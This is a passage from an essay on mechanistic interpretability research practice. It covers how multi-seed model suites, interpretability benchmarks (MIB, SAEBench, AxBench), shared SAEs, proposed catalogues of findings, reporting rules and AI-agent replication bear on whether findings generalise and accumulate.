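| 5 | 45% | Stanford's GPT-2 small |
| 10 | 26% | One size of PolyPythias |
| 25 | 11% | MultiBERTs |

A mechanism found in one model may still be rare across training runs. If it appears in all ten of ten seeds, most runs probably have it, but a fifth could still lack it. Showing that fewer than 1% lack it would take about 300 runs, all with the mechanism.

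The bound applies only to models trained with the same recipe as the seeds. Finding a circuit in all ten of the 160-million-parameter PolyPythias would provide no statistical evidence about Qwen, or even about the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Researchers can treat the fifty runs at five sizes as fifty seeds of one model only if they assume that size makes no difference.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose a reliable test for the mechanism before looking at the models. Someone who relaxes the definition after finding one seed that doesn't fit can always report ten out of ten. This is tempting with circuits because their boundaries depend on the choice of prompts and thresholds.

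A single run without the mechanism shows that the recipe doesn't always produce it, but estimating how often the recipe fails is harder. If two of ten runs lack the mechanism, for instance, that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Most findings are matters of degree, such as how much a model's performance falls when researchers remove certain heads. For these, Sellam and colleagues provide a method called the Multi-Bootstrap:

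1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 in the suite, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of test examples as in the original test, again allowing repeats.
3. Recalculate the result from these seeds and examples.
4. Repeat many times and see how widely the results vary.

If a researcher drew only new examples, the results might vary very little, but that variation would not include the uncertainty about other training runs. When the experiment changes the model, Sellam and colleagues recommend comparing each altered model with the unaltered version of the same seed, so that existing differences between seeds in task performance don't obscure the effect of the change.

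### What a suite can't separate

A suite can't show the effect of anything that all its models share. Every Pythia model trains on about 2 million tokens per step, with a learning rate that rises until about step 2,000. Van der Wal and colleagues found that one of their measures, how quickly the models' representations change, roughly follows this schedule. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the initial rise may have affected the phases they observed. The shared schedule may also be part of the reason Trott found attention to the previous token emerging at around step 1,000 in every model size.

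A second suite with a different recipe can help show whether a component's formation depends on the number of training tokens or the number of steps. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, while the Stanford runs process 0.5 million. If a component forms after 2 billion tokens regardless of the recipe, it should appear at around step 1,000 in Pythia and step 4,000 in the Stanford models. If the number of steps matters instead, it should appear at around step 1,000 in both. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) combined Pythia, the PolyPythias and the Stanford runs, and found the same phases in models with different designs and data. That makes it less likely that the phases are peculiar to Pythia, but the paper studied what models predict, and two models can make similar predictions with different circuits.

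Small size is a more serious limitation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studied the order in which models acquire skills, left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. The largest PolyPythias are exactly that size, so anyone who applied the same standard could use only those, and two of them are outliers. None of the suites in the table has several public runs of a larger model.

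Some effects barely appear in small models. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models answer questions more accurately when the relevant words occur more often in their training data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, this relationship emerged about 45% of the way through training. In smaller models it was largely absent, partly because they rarely answered correctly. Training the 410-million-parameter model with a hundred different seeds would have given a precise result that didn't hold for the larger models.

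The recipes are also ageing. Pythia's training text, the Pile, dates from 2020 and is in English. Biderman and colleagues considered a multilingual collection but decided they couldn't vouch for its quality. The Pythia models also lack the shared attention parts that most leading models now have. The suites with many seeds contain only models trained to predict text, without the later training that makes a model an assistant. These models haven't learned to refuse, so they can't show whether refusal works the same way across seeds. OLMo provides the data and code for its later training, but for a few models rather than many seeds.

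Checkpoints can show how a model changes only if they were saved around the time of the change. The MultiBERTs have none between the start and step 20,000, so Fehlauer and colleagues could not see whether those models go through the first two phases they had found in Pythia. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* sampled checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart. That spacing suits a study of skills that develop over a whole training run, but it is too wide for the circuits that Tigges and colleagues studied, which formed between 2 and 10 billion tokens. Pythia is better suited to studying these circuits because its developers saved 11 checkpoints before step 1,000, including one of the untrained model.

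### What researchers use the suites for

Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers use each suite, or for what. The published examples include some work that would have been impossible with separate models. *Start Making Sense(s)* followed the smallest Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints to see when its heads learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used Pythia's record of the order of its training text to study what models memorise. Biderman and colleagues had already used the same record to show that memorised passages were spread evenly over training, although they had expected models to memorise the most recent text best.

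Other researchers use Pythia as just another small model. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, tested the reliability of SAE scores on a single Pythia-160M and a single Apertus model. That was reasonable for their purpose, but they didn't use the suite's other seeds and checkpoints. To learn from the suite whether a finding generalizes, researchers have to test it on more than one of the suite's models.

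Pythia may simply replace GPT-2 small as the model everyone studies. Much of the best evidence on whether circuits transfer already comes from it, and Stella Biderman, who led the project, also contributed to the PolyPythias and to Tigges and colleagues' study of circuits. A suite is a better standard than a single model because researchers can at least discover which findings depend on the seed. But they could end up knowing one training recipe in great detail, and the number of models in their papers would make the evidence look broader than it is.

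Researchers who use a shared suite also inherit its faults. The Stanford team's runs crashed repeatedly when attention-layer calculations produced numbers too large for the software's format. The team fixed this, but warned that many completed runs might still have "structural flaws". *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* left out one seed because its GPT-2 medium model had a known problem. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints might not match the recorded order of the data.

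*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that, of the 40 checkpoints planned for the study from BLOOM, a multilingual model family, 10 were exact duplicates in pairs. The study dropped both members of each pair because it was impossible to tell which had the right label. Someone who had not compared the files might have concluded that the model stopped learning for a while.

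Pythia exists in two versions. EleutherAI retrained all the models with more consistent settings and replaced the original files in March 2023. It had renamed the models two months earlier, so the "350M" in an early paper is now called 410M. Anyone repeating an early study therefore needs to check which version it used. EleutherAI has kept the old files available.

### Who pays for them?

Biderman and colleagues recorded how many hours of processor time it took to train each Pythia model on A100s, then the standard Nvidia processor for this work. Training one model of each size took 136,070 hours. They trained two sets and then retrained both, so the published suite took four times as many hours.

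Pythia's developers decided against training several seeds per model because 25 would have cost about \$10 million. If that figure covers 25 runs of each size, it implies a price of about \$3 per GPU-hour. At the recorded rates, the 45 PolyPythias runs, nine extra seeds at each of five small sizes, would have taken between 37,000 and 46,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly \$110,000 to \$135,000 at that price. That is less than the cost of a single run of the 12-billion-parameter model, which took 72,300 GPU-hours.

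Few universities could easily pay to train such suites. Stability AI, best known for image generators, donated the computing power for Pythia and most of that for the PolyPythias. Google researchers made the MultiBERTs, and training each model took four and a half days on 16 of the company's processors. The Stanford team wrote that its funding was uncertain when it chose its software, and that it avoided one option partly because it might lose access to Google's hardware.

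The suites meant to make outside researchers less dependent on AI companies have thus depended heavily on gifts from them. Nothing suggests that Stability AI influenced what EleutherAI released, but a company can stop giving. Researchers may also train a suite without releasing it. Madaan and colleagues, three of whom worked at Meta, trained ten 7-billion-parameter seeds to measure how much benchmark scores vary. At Pythia's training speed, that would have taken around 235,000 GPU-hours. Van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were still not public. Releasing them would give interpretability researchers ten seeds of a model 17 times as large as the largest PolyPythias, at a small fraction of the cost of training them again.

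Storage is cheaper than training but not free. The Stanford checkpoints took up 22 terabytes, so at first the team put only some of them online and offered to mail the rest on hard drives. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* now links to all ten models on Hugging Face.

Using a suite also takes more computation than using one model, since researchers must repeat the experiment for every extra seed and checkpoint. Fehlauer and colleagues had limited computing power, so they used only five of the ten seeds at each size. Their five 410-million-parameter models included one of the outliers, which, if anything, would have made that size look less consistent. Trott's experiment ran on a laptop, but only because it measured attention in small models. Testing a circuit by patching every head in fifty models at 154 checkpoints would take much more computation.

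### A few large runs or many small ones?

The processor time for one 12-billion-parameter Pythia run is enough for many smaller runs. The last column of the table gives the earlier formula's result for a mechanism that appears in all of them.

| Model size | Hours per run | Runs for the same cost | Share of runs that could lack the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 510 | 142 | Up to 2% |
| 410M | 2,540 | 28 | Up to 10% |
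| 2.8B | 14,240 | 5 | Up to 45% |
| 12B | 72,300 | 1 | Up to 95% |

The small models allow far more certain findings, but few people care about those models. How useful the findings are depends on how well small models predict large ones. Van der Wal and colleagues are optimistic because the trajectories of their probe results had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes. But these correlations have the same weakness as Trott's, since trajectories that change at similar times will correlate strongly anyway. The largest model in the comparison also had only 410 million parameters, so the correlations can't show what happens at 12 billion.

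For a simple operation that small models can already do, such as attending to the previous token, many small runs are more useful than a few large ones. For a behaviour that appears only in larger models, small runs don't help, however many there are. Where both could contribute, it makes sense to start with small runs to find out which parts of a claim vary. If the order of steps in a circuit is the same in all 28 small models but the number of heads isn't, two or three large runs would be enough for a first check on the order. If three large runs agreed, the upper bound on how often the order differs would still be 63%, but three runs would have a good chance of revealing a common difference.

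Researchers can get several versions of a large model with less compute by retraining only the end of each run. Biderman and colleagues retrained only the last 7% in their experiment on pronouns. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, that takes about 2,300 GPU-hours, slightly less than a full run of the 410-million-parameter model. Researchers could start from the same late checkpoint several times, change the order of the remaining text each time, and check whether a circuit is still there at the end of each run.

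Branching copies from a late checkpoint would test only the later part of training. Many of the circuits researchers have studied form in the first few per cent of training, so the copies would all inherit the same ones. Branching from an early checkpoint would show more, but would take nearly as much compute as training from the start. It would also leave out the effect of different starting weights, which can be tested only with a complete new run.

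## Which other shared resources and rules would make findings add up?

Two teams can study the same model suite and still be unable to compare their results. If one team's circuit preserves 90% of a model's performance, and the other's is half the size but preserves 80%, it is unclear which method is better. A benchmark, an agreed set of tasks and scores, can settle such questions. In early 2025, researchers released three interpretability benchmarks: AxBench, SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). These address the lack of clear signals of success, which *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* treats as part of the field's incentive problem.

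### A common test for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a fifth that the team trained to contain a known circuit. The team also keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it.

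The main score compares a circuit $C$ with the full model $N$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the right answer, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Because the score depends on the circuit's size, Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then combine the results in two ways, where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit:

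$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The difference matters when some components make the right answer less likely, as the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small do. A circuit without them may favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does and score, say, 1.5. That raises CPR, for which higher is better, but worsens CMD, for which 0 is best, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CMD is the better metric for finding out how the model works.

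A fast approximation to activation patching did best on average. On the Mary-and-John task, it had a CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.02 in a small Qwen2.5 model, compared with over 0.7 for random circuits. Patching each connection exactly did best in GPT-2 small (0.02) but poorly in Qwen (0.49), so a researcher who tested only GPT-2 small would have recommended the wrong method for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

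MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, in the sum 17 + 25, the 7 and 5 add up to more than 9, so a person would carry a 1. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If a researcher has found the model's "carry" variable and copies its value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

No method found this variable convincingly, and the models may not have one. Results were better for facts about cities. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the variable for a city's continent had the predicted effect 75% of the time with a supervised method, 66% with individual neurons and 64% with SAE features. The supervised method uses the researcher's hypothesis to learn where to look. SAE features were generally no better than neurons, although SAEs are designed to find more meaningful units.

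### Tests for SAEs and steering

SAE developers had mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, and found that accuracy in rebuilding activations did not reliably predict scores on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse at rebuilding activations but did best on five of the eight measures.

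One of those measures starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise professions from biased examples, in which, for instance, all the doctors are men. The researcher switches off the few SAE features most associated with gender. If those features represent gender and little else, the classifier should become better at recognising professions. Matryoshka SAEs did well on this measure in Gemma 2 2B but had no such advantage in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well.

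David Chanin, who had contributed to SAEBench, later audited six of its measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times on each measure, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each must differ by about

$$t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (Here $t$ is about 2.78, a standard value for five measurements.) One measure tests whether switching off the features for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact. With 50 features switched off, the required difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094. On the most reliable measure, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept and uses 113 datasets, it was less than 0.01.

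Besides noise, there was a problem with how scores changed during training. With 500 features switched off, scores on the profession and classifier measures fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using either measure to evaluate SAEs. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs somewhat, but they also did well on other measures.

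The benchmark was least helpful for comparing similar SAEs, which is what developers usually need to do. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 scores, and on several scores each seed produced a different winner. If the scores were pure noise, this would happen $\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{2}{4} = 37.5\%$ of the time on any given score.

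*AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means changing what a model writes, such as making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering a question about cooking. Prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at this, and SAEs did poorly against simple alternatives. Since anyone can put "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" in a prompt, an SAE has to offer something more to be worth using.

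*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Using supervision to select and label the features brought SAEs close to the level of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, on the same benchmark. The SAEs' weaker results in AxBench may therefore have been partly due to the choice of features. But SAEs were appealing partly because they find features without labelled examples, and adding supervision gives up some of that advantage. Because both studies used the same benchmark, readers can at least see which change improved the results.

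### What if researchers learn to beat the benchmark?

Biecek and colleagues object that benchmarks are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They describe a "benchmark treadmill" in which researchers learn to score well on one benchmark, exhaust it and move to the next, and what they learned about the old one loses its value.

A contest based on MIB, which the BlackboxNLP workshop ran in 2025, shows how this could happen in interpretability. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team combined several ways of finding circuits and raised the best CPR for the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5 from 1.63 to 1.88. On CMD, the combination did no better than the best existing method. The team's circuits favoured the right answer more strongly, but they didn't behave more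 like the model.

Another team improved the search for variables by letting the method transform activations more flexibly during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate for the variable representing a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. For instance, it could work out from the digits 7 and 5 that a sum needs a carry, even if the model never computes one. A simpler version of the team's method did about as well, which is somewhat reassuring, but Arad and colleagues say the results need more controls.

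The statistician David Donoho is more optimistic about such contests. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that research speeds up when a field combines shared data, shared code that others can run, and challenges with agreed scores. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility". If a challenge lacks shared code, outsiders learn who won but cannot inspect the winning method or build on it. On this account, researchers can still chase a poorly chosen score, but shared code lets others see how they achieved it.

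The history of SAEBench supports him. Karvonen and colleagues released their code and SAEs, which let Chanin test SAEBench's measures about a year later. Chanin also published his code and SAEs, so others can check his audit. In cognitive science, by contrast, a large replication analysis cited in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) found that 38% of the code was unusable and that researchers could reproduce only 31% of the workflows.

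Donoho's argument works best where everyone knows the right answer, as when a program recognises a photograph of a cat. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so sharing everything could also help researchers improve quickly at the wrong task. Benchmark developers can reduce this risk by including cases with known answers, such as MIB's fifth model or the artificial data Chanin used to test SAEs. But these cases are simpler than real models, so a method that succeeds on them may fail elsewhere.

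A challenge also needs participants. Only four teams entered the BlackboxNLP contest, with ten methods in total, and only one team tried the search for variables.

### Does a shared SAE spread shared errors?

Pretrained SAEs help researchers who can't afford to train their own. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides them for Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope provides them for Llama 3.1. The Gemma Scope SAEs tested in SAEBench range from about 16,000 features to a million. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts fitted lenses for open models, also lets people browse, label and discuss SAE features.

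Researchers use these collections. SAEBench, MIB and Chanin's audit all tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, so their results are not independent evidence about SAEs in general. MIB's finding that SAE features are no better than neurons strictly applies only to the SAEs in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

One known fault in SAEs is feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. Since every pig is a mammal, the SAE can represent a pig with one feature rather than two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal". A researcher who studies the apparent mammal feature will get misleading results for pigs, and so will anyone else who downloads the SAE and studies that feature.

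Suppose an SAE has a 10% chance of missing some concept. If ten teams each trained their own, about one team would miss it, and the others would notice the discrepancy. If all ten used the same SAE, there would be a 10% chance that they all missed it and nobody noticed.

Developers could reduce the risk by releasing several SAEs for each layer, with different seeds and training texts, as the developers of multi-seed model suites do. Researchers could then do most of their work on one SAE and check the main result on two others. A shared SAE does have an advantage over ten private ones, because a single correction reaches all its users.

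### A catalogue of findings

Biecek and colleagues point out that findings are scattered across papers, blog posts and companies' internal documents, which makes even sound ones hard to find and use. They propose three linked catalogues, of datasets, models and findings. The model catalogue would record which models are derived from which others, so if someone found a bias in a Qwen model, researchers could look for it in the models derived from that one.

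Each entry in the catalogue of findings would describe one finding about one version of a model, in a standard vocabulary, with links to data and to code that others could run. Biecek and colleagues want a non-profit consortium to manage the catalogue independently of any AI company. The consortium would verify entries to different levels and delay publication of findings that could help attackers. Their precedent is MITRE ATT&CK, a continuously updated catalogue of hackers' methods that has become a standard in the security industry.

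The proposal addresses the fragmentation that led one group to rediscover another's results. The precedent is imperfect because security experts can often agree on what an attacker did, whereas interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as a feature or as the same circuit. An entry for Pythia-160M that said only "has induction heads: yes" would hide the conflicting reports, so entries would have to record the test as well as the result.

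Biecek and colleagues accept that it may be too early to design the platform in detail, and that the platform would need many years of funding because such a catalogue quickly becomes outdated. Neuronpedia shows that researchers will use a shared record of SAE features, but there is no comparable evidence for a catalogue of circuits and other mechanisms.

### Rules for papers

Some improvements require no new institution. The easiest is for researchers to state which models a claim covers. "GPT-2 small copies names with these heads" takes no more work to write than "language models copy names with these heads", and a reviewer can check the wording in a minute. The finding would be no more general, but later researchers would know what remained untested.

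Testing a second model family takes more work, though it can expose mistakes quickly, as exact patching in Qwen did. It can't establish that a finding is general. By the formula used earlier for seeds, a mechanism present in both families could still be absent from up to 78% of families, even if the two were a random sample, which they never are.

Papers should also report how much results vary between seeds and include a null case, where the method should find nothing. MIB includes random circuits for this purpose, and Chanin scored SAEs with random weights. Either precaution can take little compute when the experiment is small. Training a large SAE on even three seeds may take too much compute, in which case stating clearly that there was only one run would be better than nothing.

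*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes a broader checklist, which asks researchers to:

1. define the problem they want to solve;
2. identify who would use the result;
3. propose a concrete action;
4. test that action;
5. use realistic models and data;
6. judge success by practical criteria, such as whether the method beats prompting and fine-tuning, works in other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

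The comparison with prompting is especially useful because interpretability methods are otherwise compared only with one another, which the paper calls "grading on a curve". But the checklist suits methods better than discoveries. The original Mary-and-John circuit had no immediate practical use, yet many later studies built on it. The paper classes that work as exploratory research, which it considers essential, so reviewers would be wrong to treat all six points as requirements.

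It is also unclear how much checklists change what researchers do. Bai and colleagues note that leading machine-learning conferences already ask about statistical significance and reproducibility, yet they found code that failed to run correctly in human projects as well as in AI agents' work. Some of those projects may never have gone through such a conference, but the result suggests that reviewers need to check researchers' checklist answers.

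Conferences could also reserve space for replications and negative results. There are signs of progress. ICML has published SAEBench, MIB and a largely negative study of SAEs, and BlackboxNLP has run a shared contest, but stronger measures seem to be rare. In May 2026, Biecek and colleagues were still asking conferences to create a submission category for close analysis of existing models and to tell reviewers to value such analysis as highly as new methods. A separate category would help only if employers also gave credit for the papers in it.

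### Can AI agents do the checking?

The experts in Bai and colleagues' study took 2.2 hours on average to check a project by hand. At that rate, checking all 21,575 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2025 would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. AI agents could make routine checks practical, including tests of whether a finding holds in a new model. Bai and colleagues' system, MechEvalAgent, attempts these tests.

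Agents have to run the code for this to be worthwhile, because an AI reviewer that only reads papers would be a poor substitute for replication. MechEvalAgent agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of judgements, but agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code or gave it only the written report.

Researchers can check the agents in turn. For example, in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) used coding agents to rebuild 12 models that make predictions from patients' records. They first tested each model on artificial data in which a single medical code determined the outcome, to see whether it learned the pattern. They then shuffled the outcomes so that there was no pattern to learn. They added further tests and human review before running the full experiments.

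Putting all 12 models in one framework let Pollet and McDermott check whether a decade of research had produced better ones, and they found that newer models were not consistently better. The best model combined an older technique, gradient-boosted trees, with much more information about each patient. The comparisons were also fairly stable: any two models ranked in the same order 76% to 92% of the time between different sets of tasks and hospitals' data.

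Interpretability researchers could copy this procedure by having an agent look for circuits first in a model whose circuit they already know, such as MIB's fifth model, and then in a model with random weights. Passing both tests would show that the agent's code works, but not that the agent followed the original study's method. Pollet and McDermott acknowledge that their versions may contain errors, and they did not consult the original developers. So when an agent fails to replicate a finding, researchers should investigate why before rejecting the finding.

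### Which proposals are worth trying first?

Nobody has yet measured whether any of these proposals makes interpretability findings accumulate faster. The table orders them roughly by how much evidence there is for the problem each one addresses.

| Proposal | Cost | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|
| State which models a claim covers | Almost none | Indirect: many findings do not transfer |
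| Report variation over seeds and a null case | Low for small experiments, high for large ones | Strong but indirect: both have exposed unreliable results |
| Test a second model family | Moderate | Strong but indirect: results often change |
| Shared benchmarks | Moderate, with regular maintenance | Direct: they have exposed weak methods and prompted better ones, though some scores are unreliable |
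| Replication by AI agents | Falling, plus human checks | Early but promising |
| Several SAEs for each layer | Moderate to high | Indirect: SAEs differ between seeds |
| Replication tracks and credit | Little money, but reviewers' time | Very little |
| Catalogue of findings | High, for many years | Almost none for mechanisms |

Reviewers could start asking for the first two immediately. The best direct evidence is for benchmarks. Funding audits of existing benchmarks is probably more useful than funding new ones, since a bad measure can mislead everyone who uses it.

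The catalogue comes last because it is expensive and untested, but a small version would test the idea cheaply. Researchers could start with the circuits reported in Pythia, use agents to rerun the published code, and record each result with the test that produced it. If they could not agree on how to describe the circuits in one well-studied suite of models, a catalogue for every model would be premature.
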